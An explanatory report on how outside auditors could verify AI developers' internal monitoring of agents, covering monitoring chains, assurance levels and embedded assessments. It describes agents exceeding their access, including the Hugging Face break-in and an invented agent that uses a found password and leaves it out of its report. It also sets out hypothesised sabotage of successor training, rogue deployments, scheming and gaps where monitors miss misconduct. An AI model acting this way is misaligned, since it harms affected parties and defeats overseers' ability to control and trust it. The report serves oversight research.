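# External audits of AI developers' internal safety monitoring: how to verify that it is in place and working

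## What internal AI monitoring is and why outsiders are asked to check it

In an external audit of internal AI monitoring, a body independent of an AI company checks whether the company monitors the AI agents that work inside it and acts on what it finds. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a code repository or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. The developers discussed here, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and use them in their own work. This monitoring is new, and nearly everything the public knows about it comes from the developers themselves.

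### Agents at work before any release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes in this term internal testing and the use of models to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate or monitor other models.

AI developers' internal use of agents is large and growing quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the developers' latest figures. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and by November Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every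 working day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. Employees outside research use agents too. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, though every figure behind that claim comes from OpenAI, which sells the product.

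An agent in this position has roughly the same access as an employee. This may include production code, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who copies them run the model), the tests that inform release decisions, and the controls that launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues add that internal agents may work under fewer restrictions than the models that customers use. An agent can delete data or leak a password on its first day of use, before the model is released. In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

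Slower kinds of damage worry some researchers more. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, interferes with the training of its successor or sabotages the tests of it. The developer then deploys the successor without knowing that it has the same fault. They present this as a risk, not as something that has happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted a more limited inquiry for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with those companies' participation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates by itself without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive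 to do so. This is a judgement about what the agents could do, not a finding that they had set up such a deployment.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, is less worried. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he says there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. If he is right, the more dramatic scenarios are less likely, but developers still need to monitor agents, because an agent with no aim beyond its present task can break into a system to complete it.

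### One run through the monitoring chain

Developers describe their monitoring in scattered public documents. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used these to piece together a generic version. It consists of extensive logging, automated flags, filters, summaries, and limited human review of a minority of cases. They warn that any particular company's monitoring may not work exactly this way. The run below (one agent's work on one task, from start to finish) is invented but passes through the same stages.

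An engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly data job has slowed down, and goes to lunch.

1. While the agent works, a logging service records every command it issues and every reply it receives. Forty minutes in, the agent finds that it has no permission to open a storage area. It comes across a colleague's password in an old configuration file and uses it. The job speeds up again, and the agent's closing message to the engineer mentions the repair but not the password.
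2. A monitor reads the log a few minutes later. Monitors are software, often AI models themselves.
3. The monitor marks the run as suspicious, because the agent used a password that nobody had issued to it. This mark is a flag.
4. Filters sort the flag along with thousands of others. They remove duplicates and familiar false alarms and rank what remains, and another AI model writes a short summary of the case.
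5. A member of the safety staff reads the summary, opens the full log and concludes that the monitor was right.
6. She records an incident, with the time, the systems that the agent reached and the names of the people she has told.
7. The head of security, who has the authority to do so, cancels the password, orders a search for similar runs and narrows the permissions of agents that do this sort of work. He then reports the case to the company's safety committee.

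### Where the chain can break

Now take the same agent and the same password on a worse day.

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that monitoring examines. If a machine restarts and the log loses ten minutes, a monitor may find nothing wrong in the log that remains. Monitoring can also miss a whole run if an engineer starts the agent through a tool that the monitoring does not reach. A high coverage figure can mislead, because even a tiny gap can contain the run that matters. OpenAI put the unmonitored part of its agents' traffic below 0.1%, as Charnock and colleagues recount, yet the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

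Even when a monitor reads the log, it may not flag the use of a password that worked. The catch rate is the share of actual misconduct that monitors flag within the activity they examine. It depends partly on money, because reading everything with the most capable monitor is very expensive. Developers therefore often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep the stronger ones for activity they consider risky, which probably doesn't include a nightly data job.

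Even if the monitor does raise a flag, a filter may discard it as routine. Anthropic has acknowledged, as Charnock and colleagues note, that it occasionally changes its filters without measuring how much real misconduct still reaches the next stage, and that it has not extensively evaluated the summary and human review stages.

People review very few of the transcripts (the written records of runs) that monitors flag. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in two thousand, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues draw from two of the company's publications. Since only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, of which people see one in a million or fewer. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to set reporting standards, treat the ratio as a sign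 that developers are handing oversight to machines. They are right about that, but whether the oversight is bad depends on the filters. Fifty reviews may be enough if the filters select the right cases, while a few hundred more would not help much if they select the wrong ones. Nobody outside the company can tell from the ratio alone how well the filters select.

A review can also come too late. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a developer as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public descriptions, and they ask whether that is short enough given how quickly agents act. In the invented run, an agent with a stolen password could easily copy the contents of the storage area in half an hour.

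The last links are the least technical and the ones outsiders know least about. Our reviewer might simply message the engineer, who changes the password, and nobody records an incident. If the same thing happens in three teams in the same month, nobody sees a pattern. Or she might record it, but the record sits in a queue because no one has the authority to restrict the agents involved. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published safety policies and the relevant laws and found plenty about access controls and monitoring software, but no one named as responsible for incident reporting or as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute agents. They did find a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment, but none for cutting it back. They add that such people may well exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

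In all of these versions, the developer can truthfully say "we monitor our agents", because the statement is true if some monitor reads some activity, regardless of how much it reads, how well, or whether anything happens afterwards. Modest weaknesses also compound along the chain. If each of the seven links works for 90% of the bad runs that reach it, only about 48% of bad runs (0.9⁷) end in a decision. Inspecting any single link would not reveal that more than half of the misconduct leads to nothing.

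### Testing a model and auditing an organisation

Most outside scrutiny of AI has so far focused on models rather than on developers' internal monitoring. In a model evaluation, the evaluator sends questions or scenarios to a model, usually through the sort of application programming interface (API) that customers use, and analyses the replies. The results can reveal important things, such as that a model is skilled at hacking or lies about what it has done. But they reveal nothing about the monitoring chain, because the evaluator sees only the model's replies, which are the same whether or not the developer logs the exchange or anyone reviews the flags. If the evaluator's questions do set off an alarm, that alarm protects the service to customers, and the developer may monitor its own agents quite differently.

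A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would establish much, because outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matches the original, which changes constantly as models gain new tools and permissions. Their best evidence is a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring with access close to that of staff. Several groups now propose this arrangement, called an embedded assessment, as a standard. Among other things, the reviewer found a fault in how the company's systems selected activity to monitor. METR called the fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. One person's three weeks on part of one system is limited evidence for general conclusions, but it shows that a reviewer working inside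 a company can find kinds of faults that no set of questions to the model would have exposed.

The usual timetable of model evaluations is also too short for auditing internal monitoring. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a standard under which at least twenty business days are often necessary. Four days may be enough to run a reduced set of biology questions, but not to establish whether reviewers kept up with their flags throughout a quarter, including any week when half of them were busy with a launch.

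An audit examines the whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor looks at software, computing hardware and governance together. Testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a finding about the whole is what the paper calls an abstraction error. For example, a monitor might perform very well in laboratory tests while nobody at the company reads the flags it raises. Audits also need to be combined with tests of the model itself, because an auditor who finds every part of the monitoring process in order still does not know how the model would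 behave without monitoring.

Outsiders are asked to check a developer's monitoring because the developer's own staff work for the company that could be harmed by a bad finding, and their employer decides what they can tell the public. Brundage and colleagues compare this arrangement to pupils checking their own homework. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes outside evidence on how far developers have automated their research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, since internal teams know their systems far better. That is true, and it is compatible with an audit, in which the developer's staff run the monitoring and the auditor only examines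 it.

The alternative they have in mind is already used in finance. A company's management draws up the accounts, and an outside auditor with access to the ledgers checks them against published rules. The auditor does not redo the bookkeeping. She follows a few transactions from the first invoice to the final balance, tests whether controls such as a second signature worked during the year, samples the rest, and publishes an opinion while the ledgers stay confidential. Bank supervisors go further and work on site. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank this way, the bank must provide a lockable office, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. Some of these practices, such as providing a lockable office,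 transfer easily to AI, but others do not. Accounting has settled rules, and American auditors answer to a board that inspects their work. AI has no such board, and Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one. Missing money also tends to leave a discrepancy in the accounts, while a list of flags shows no sign of the misconduct that monitors missed.

An auditor therefore faces three questions. The first is what an audit can establish: that a monitor exists, that the whole chain worked throughout a stated period, or that the chain is good enough for the risk. The second is which standard to judge by, since the developers themselves wrote the safety policies that describe most of these controls. The third is how a few people can reach a sound conclusion about tens of millions of transcripts a week when the developer may let them see only part of its systems.

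## Turning a developer's assurances into claims that can be tested

An auditor needs to settle the wording of a developer's claims before collecting evidence. Otherwise, everyone involved will be tempted to pick the wording that suits the evidence. For example, if a developer promised only to "monitor" its agents and the auditor discovers that nobody read the flags in August, the developer can answer that monitoring doesn't include review.

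### Keeping a promise and promising enough

By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to control the risk.

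A compliance result depends on how much the developer promised, so a developer that writes its own framework can improve its result by promising less. Suppose a developer's framework commits safety staff to reviewing every serious flag within ten working days, and the records show that they did so for all 212 serious flags in a quarter. The developer has complied, but a reviewer judging adequacy would probably fail the arrangement, because an agent with a stolen password needs only minutes to do damage. A second developer that promises review within an hour and manages it for 80% of its flags has broken its promise, but it is very likely better protected than the first.

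Compliance is nevertheless the easier place to start. The auditor compares conduct with a text, whereas adequacy depends on how dangerous the agents are, which experts dispute. But readers may take "compliant" to mean "safe". Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the possible harms of these reviews, though they are referring to inaccurate results. An accurate result can also create one if the report doesn't state clearly whether the review assessed compliance or adequacy.

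Even a compliance review needs some interpretation, because frameworks tend to be general. Homewood and colleagues describe three approaches. The reviewer can use the framework's text as it stands, turn it into a list of specific controls and check that each is in place, or turn it into a set of processes and judge whether each has reached a target level of maturity. For example, the sentence "we will watch internal use for signs of misalignment" might become the control "every tool that starts an agent sends its logs to a monitor", or the process "the company has a documented routine for finding new tools and connecting them, and staff follow it". The control gives a firmer result because a single unconnected tool fails it, but the process stays useful for longer in a company whose engineers build new tools every month. For monitoring, an auditor probably wants both, so that she can test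 the control and use the process as a reason to expect that the result will still hold next quarter.

### Working on paper and working in practice

Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operation. A control has an effective design if it would do its job whenever people followed it. It has operating effectiveness if it worked throughout a stated period. Security auditors use this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which cloud companies commission to reassure their customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months to a year.

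Suppose a developer requires one of two trained reviewers to read every serious flag within four hours, day or night, with a deputy on call. The auditor reads the rule and the rota, checks the alert settings, follows one flag from the monitor to the final decision, and concludes that the control is well designed. She then samples flags from the whole quarter and finds that in the second week of September, sixty serious flags waited five days because both reviewers had moved to a model launch team and nobody had told the deputy. The control therefore fails the test of operation, but an auditor who came in October and looked only at the rota would have approved it.

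A control can also run reliably and still fail to do its job. A monitor might work without downtime all quarter and read every run that engineers start through the company's official tool, while half the engineers start their agents some other way. Auditors therefore normally examine a control's design first, because there is little point in testing how reliably it operated if it could not have worked.

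The two tests need different evidence. Organisation charts, written procedures and system documentation mostly provide evidence about design. To learn about operation, the auditor needs interviews with the people who do the work and access to the monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. This is a benefit of outside review, as they note, but it also makes the weeks of the auditor's visit unrepresentative of the rest of the year. A test of operation should therefore cover a period before the staff knew about the audit.

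Audit findings can quickly go out of date, as a pilot at OpenAI shows. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot is good evidence that the system had weaknesses in July, but the public has only OpenAI's word about its condition since then.

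### How sure the auditor has to be

Financial auditors offer two levels of confidence and agree on one before they start. An annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, so a clever fraud can still go undetected. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states a positive opinion, for instance that a control operated effectively during the year. A review of quarterly accounts usually gives limited assurance. The auditor relies mainly on questions to management and comparisons of figures, does far less detailed testing, and states her conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to her attention that suggests a material error. Security auditors give reasonable assurance in SOC 2 reports.

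A calculation shows why the negative wording is weaker. Suppose staff handle 5% of serious flags late. An auditor who checks ten flags at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding all ten on time. If she checks 59, the chance falls to just under 5%. So if she found all 59 on time, she could say with 95% confidence that staff handled fewer than 5% late, while after ten timely flags she could say little more than that she had seen nothing wrong. Accounting standards leave the amount of evidence to the auditor's judgement and don't tie either level to a percentage, so these figures only illustrate the difference in effort.

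A report's title is a poor guide to the level of assurance it gives. Homewood and colleagues chose the word "review" deliberately, because an audit typically involves more formal procedures and gives more assurance. Other authors use "assessment", "evaluation" or "audit" without making that distinction, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale for the field, the AI Assurance Levels. The level can also vary between claims in the same report. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that reviewers answered serious flags within four hours, since the flags are dated and the auditor can sample them. It is much harder to see how anyone could give reasonable assurance that the monitors would catch a capable agent trying to escape notice. An honest report might well give reasonable assurance on the first claim and limited assurance, or none, on the second.

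### Apollo Research's claims

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly subverting their developers to pursue goals the developers did not intend), has gone furthest in turning all this into a method for AI. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside a company verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and says many come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

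The word "falsify" is what separates this from a general inspection. Each claim has to be something that evidence could overturn. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently about its models:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that it has no propensity to do so;
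- it never attempted subversion during internal deployment;
- subversive reasoning would be detected.

OpenAI adopted this list, slightly reworded, for a pilot with Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's version, whose fourth claim is that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". A developer could make that claim if its model's reasoning were readable. To claim that subversive reasoning would be *detected*, it would also need something that reads the reasoning and recognises the problem. OpenAI may have intended no difference, since the same announcement says Apollo's task includes assessing whether the company's safeguards would detect such behaviour. An auditor would still have to get the two sides to agree on one word, because a developer with legible models and poor monitors would meet the "detectable" version of the claim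 but not the "detected" one.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applies the method to the monitoring of internal agents. Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive. The paper proposes six claims about detection, beginning with coverage, capability and trust. It leaves out containment, meaning measures such as sandboxes (sealed-off environments) that limit the damage an agent can do. It focuses on whether the developer would notice an agent that subverts a monitor and disclose the incident appropriately.

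The coverage claim is that monitors "are deployed across all internal deployment contexts". To confirm it, an auditor would need a list of every way agents run inside the company, drawn from records kept outside the monitoring team, such as computing bills and access permissions. She would then compare the list with what the monitors receive. One context without a monitor would refute the claim. A monitor can also be deployed in a context but read only a tenth of the runs there, so the auditor has to establish how much it reads.

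The capability claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment (agents operating without any human's knowledge) if one occurred. Clean logs cannot confirm this, because a company could see a quarter without alarms whether its agents behaved well or its monitors missed their misconduct. The evidence has to come from test cases, harmless known examples of misconduct that the auditor puts through the live system. The claim gains support if the monitors flag nearly all of a varied set that the developer didn't choose, at least for the kinds of misconduct tested. It loses support if they miss realistic cases, or if a real incident comes to light another way, such as through a complaint from another company. The claim also needs to specify a detection rate, since no monitor catches everything.

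The third claim is that "the monitors are trusted". This describes an attitude, so it would be true of any monitors the developer trusted. An auditor would have to restate it, perhaps as "no monitor deliberately overlooks misconduct, and no agent can change what a monitor does". Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, so a monitor may share the faults of the model whose logs it reads. To test for this, the auditor could give a monitor the same misdeed twice, once in a run by a copy of itself and once in a run by an unrelated model. If the monitor flags only the unrelated model's run, the claim is refuted. Equal treatment of the two runs would mildly support the claim, as would records showing that only authorised people can alter the monitor's instructions and code. This is the hardest of the three claims to confirm, because a monitor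 that behaves well in every test may still behave differently outside them.

These claims also depend on one another. A developer can support the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal deployment only if its monitoring covered the models' activity and would have detected an attempt. If the claim about coverage or the one about capability is refuted, the developer can no longer support this assurance, even if the auditor found no subversion.

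Charnock and colleagues would also have assessors check whether the developer escalates and reviews flags appropriately. An auditor could test the claim that it does by tracing a sample of serious flags to dated decisions by people with the authority to make them, and by comparing the incident register with what the board and the public were told. A serious flag with no decision would count against the claim, as would an incident that staff discussed in their messages but never entered in the register.

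### One assurance, rewritten

The word "monitor" is itself ambiguous. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes human review of flags along with the software. A developer that says "we monitor our internal agents" might mean both or only the automated part. Suppose that an auditor and an invented developer agree to deal with the automated part first. They might end up with this:

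> Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, a monitor read the complete log of at least 99.9% of runs by AI agents on systems that the company owns or rents, within one hour of the end of each run. The 99.9% figure covers runs by unreleased models and runs during training and testing. It does not cover the runs on the attached list of exceptions, which gives the number of runs, the reason and the manager responsible for each.

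The population is every agent run on systems that the company owns or rents. The sentence about training and testing matters because a developer could otherwise take "internal agents" to mean only those that help its engineers, and leave out those it is testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested.

If the parties don't precisely define the population a claim covers, they can end up disagreeing about it later, as Apollo and OpenAI did in December 2026. The terms of their pilot limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI took the entire scope to be part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and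 that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side publicly identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the phrase "specific models" was too vague to settle the scope. One of Apollo's four claims concerns internal use, and evidence from a training run could not settle that claim.

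The testable claim covers a full quarter that ended before the auditor arrived. "We monitor" is in the present tense and specifies no period, so a developer can respond to any past failure by describing its current system.

The parties chose to measure the share of runs whose complete log a monitor read within an hour. A run doesn't count if the monitor reads only the agent's closing message or catches up at the end of the month. This measure gives a two-minute run the same weight as a two-week run, so the parties might reasonably prefer to count hours of activity or amounts of text.

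The threshold is 99.9%. If the company's agents completed 48 million runs outside the exceptions, monitors could miss 48,000 of them without making the claim false. The auditor can give a separate opinion on whether that threshold is adequate. For the claim itself, it matters that the parties fixed the threshold before anyone had looked at the quarter's data, because a developer that looks first will tend to set it just below its result.

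Some exceptions are legitimate, such as one for a machine with no network connection, which cannot send its logs anywhere within the hour. But a long enough list of exceptions can make the claim meaningless. Say there were 50 million runs, with 2 million on the list, and monitors read 47.96 million of the other 48 million. The claim is true, because monitors read 99.92% of the runs it covers. But they read only 95.92% of all the company's runs, and the report should give both numbers. The developer also has to close the list before the quarter begins, so that it cannot reclassify a gap as an exception after somebody has found it.

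The auditor can now say in advance that the developer's claim is false if records from outside the monitoring system show that more than one run in a thousand went unread. A second claim would cover how people respond to flags, for example that in the same quarter a person with authority to restrict agents decided on at least 95% of serious flags within four hours.

The auditor may still be unable to say whether a claim is true if the developer withholds the records she needs. Nightingale, a non-profit that works on AI safety, expects this to happen in the OpenAI pilot, and predicts in a memo quoted by Infobae that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be a proper result, whereas with a vague claim the same lack of evidence could easily have led to a vaguely favourable report.

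### Risks that nobody made a claim about

One objection is that a developer will offer the claims it expects to pass. The auditor then spends months confirming them, while the main danger is something nobody at the company thought to mention. Even a good list of claims can leave out something important. monika_j and Hobbhahn set containment aside, so a developer could meet their requirements for detection and still have an agent that does its damage before anyone can stop it.

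Someone other than the developer can choose the claims. Apollo wrote its lists itself and wants every developer to be able to make the same statements, so readers can learn something when a company declines to make one.

The developer could also be asked to claim explicitly that the list is complete. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that they have identified all the relevant threats. An auditor could refute that claim by naming one serious threat that the developer had overlooked, but she could hardly confirm it. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well.

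The other approach is open-ended inquiry, in which the outsider decides what to look for. OpenAI plans to use both. While Apollo tests its four claims, METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and changes them as it learns more, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. But it can do this only within the selected run and the agreed access, so neither METR nor Apollo would find a problem elsewhere in the company. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to be broader, so that they find more "unknown unknowns".

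Open-ended inquiry, however, has no pass mark. If METR searches for three months and finds nothing, readers cannot easily tell whether there was nothing to find or METR looked in the wrong places. They also cannot compare the result with last year's or with another developer's. Fixed claims allow these comparisons and require the developer to commit to them before the evidence is in.

The objection is therefore right about an audit that tests only claims the developer picked, but much weaker against one that reserves time for the auditor's own suspicions. Pursuing those suspicions can also produce new claims to test. A list drawn up beforehand probably would not have included the selection fault that METR's reviewer found at Anthropic. Once someone finds such a fault, the developer can claim to have fixed it, and the next auditor can check.

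## The standards proposed for auditing AI developers

Even a claim that specifies what would make it false leaves open how long the auditor should stay, what she may look at, how far she should trust the developer's own account, and who may read her findings. Accountants have professional standards for these matters. Several groups have proposed standards for AI since 2025, and companies can also obtain older, more general certificates that address some of the same matters. The most procedurally detailed proposals don't specify what share of runs monitors must read, what share of misconduct they must catch, or how many hours a flag may wait, so those thresholds still have to come from the claims themselves.

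### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit launched that month, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Each of the four levels sets what the audit covers, how much access auditors have, how long the audit lasts and how honest the developer is assumed to be. At the two lower levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. The two higher levels also address deliberate deception.

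In the earlier example of the developer with the four-hour rule, sixty serious flags were left waiting for review after its two reviewers changed teams in September. An auditor's chance of discovering this depends on the level of the audit.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit covers one AI system and typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, can switch some of its safety filters on and off, and reads its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). She learns much less about the organisation. She gets an organisation chart, a list of key staff, written statements from the company and some interviews about who reports to whom, and she mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. She might hear about the two reviewers, the four-hour rule and the deputy, but she would be unlikely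 to discover what happened in September. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit at this level gives little confidence about internal deployment and cannot detect gaps between documents and actual practice. Under some standards in other fields, it would not count as an audit.

**AAL-2** audits provide moderate assurance. They take months at least and cover one or more systems along with the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access (to some of a model's internals), samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions and past incidents. She also interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. She relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, for example by reading escalation logs and comparing what staff do with what the policy requires.

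Her chance of finding the September failure depends on how she samples. If she asks for the logs of three of the quarter's 13 weeks, chosen at random, she has a 23% chance of including the bad week. If the company had 600 serious flags that quarter and she draws 30 at random, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 60 late ones. Either way, she assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. She can find sloppiness in the areas she examines, but probably not a group of agents that the company has kept off its records.

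At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, a lead auditor stays for several years and uses many subcontractors. The audit covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it, and the auditor has authority to examine any system, process or decision. She has white-box access (full access to the models' internals) and can read relevant internal communications about safety and security as staff write them. She could notice the reviewers' move in the week it happened.

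Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to uncover most concealment. But they say a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high, partly because the auditors assume their monitoring infrastructure works as intended. That assumption matters particularly when the audit covers monitoring. If the auditor's automated checks use the same logs as the developer's monitors, a missing log could cause both to fail.

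At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume that a well-funded company will exploit any opportunity to cheat. They work continuously, in several teams that share no tools or suppliers, and inspect sites without notice. They use logs that reveal tampering, take apart samples of hardware to look for interference, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They would consider whether the company had altered the dates on the sixty flags, and would be able to find out. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and think such audits may be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

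They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, auditors can already do it, and it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Mistakes at these companies have worse consequences, which justifies more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's word. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. Their estimates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 were much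 more tentative.

AAL-1 is too low a minimum for internal monitoring, because a developer could pass without any outsider having seen a monitor operating. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would gather the evidence needed to test claims about what the monitoring covers or how the developer handles flags.

The levels also suit whole-company audits better than narrow ones. METR's pilot at Anthropic lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but its reviewer tested live internal systems that an AAL-1 auditor would not have access to. A single level would misdescribe such a review, so a report on it should state its scope, access and duration separately.

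Brundage and colleagues also propose checking things more often if they change quickly. Auditors would examine governance and incident response once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after releases or incidents, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily. Internal monitoring needs all of these because the rule on who may restrict an agent might stay the same for years, while engineers may add new ways of starting agents every week.

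### Assessment from inside the company

Charnock and colleagues address internal agents directly, so their recommendations, from September 2026, are more specific. They want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas:

- internal monitoring, including coverage, accuracy, and the escalation and review of flags;
- security controls and permissions, which limit what an agent can do even when monitoring fails;
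- model alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether today's alignment methods will still work on more capable models.

In the first area, evaluators would put agent activity through the live monitoring system to see whether monitors read it. They would also check the developer's reported catch rates and follow flags through filters and queues to see whether anyone reviewed them in time to prevent harm. The other two areas affect how much depends on monitoring. If agents work behind strong barriers, a missed flag is likely to lead to less damage than if they can reach a model's weights.

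The evaluator would have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is more appropriate. The developer would grant requests for further relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell her.

The Frontier Model Forum takes nearly the opposite view of access. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That is sensible when everyone knows what the assessor needs, such as when repeating a test with published instructions. It works less well for audits of monitoring, because somebody has to decide what is necessary before anyone knows where the faults are. METR's reviewer at Anthropic, for instance, could hardly have justified in advance a request for the details that exposed the selection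 fault.

Access parity creates a confidentiality risk, because an evaluator with a desk in the building may overhear plans that are unrelated to her work but useful to competitors. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, logs of what evaluators open, limits on what they take away and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Parity can also give an evaluator too little access. If the developer's own risk team cannot see some of the agents, she cannot see them either and would need to use her right to request more access.

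Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because internal systems change too quickly for a single visit to provide lasting assurance. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept repeated reviews without a fixed end date, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Some other industries already have continuous oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot process animals for human food without a federal inspector present.

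The work could be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries used roughly $400,000 in API credits, as much as some entire AAL-1 audits might cost. Routine monitoring reviews should need less per case, but an evaluator who reads logs every week will still need a large computing budget. Long stays could also make evaluators too friendly with the people they assess, so the proposal includes periodic checks of the findings by colleagues who work elsewhere.

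Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report would cover what they examined, their findings and the evidence for them, what remained uncertain, and which recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. It would then publish its own response, with reasons for any recommendation it declined.

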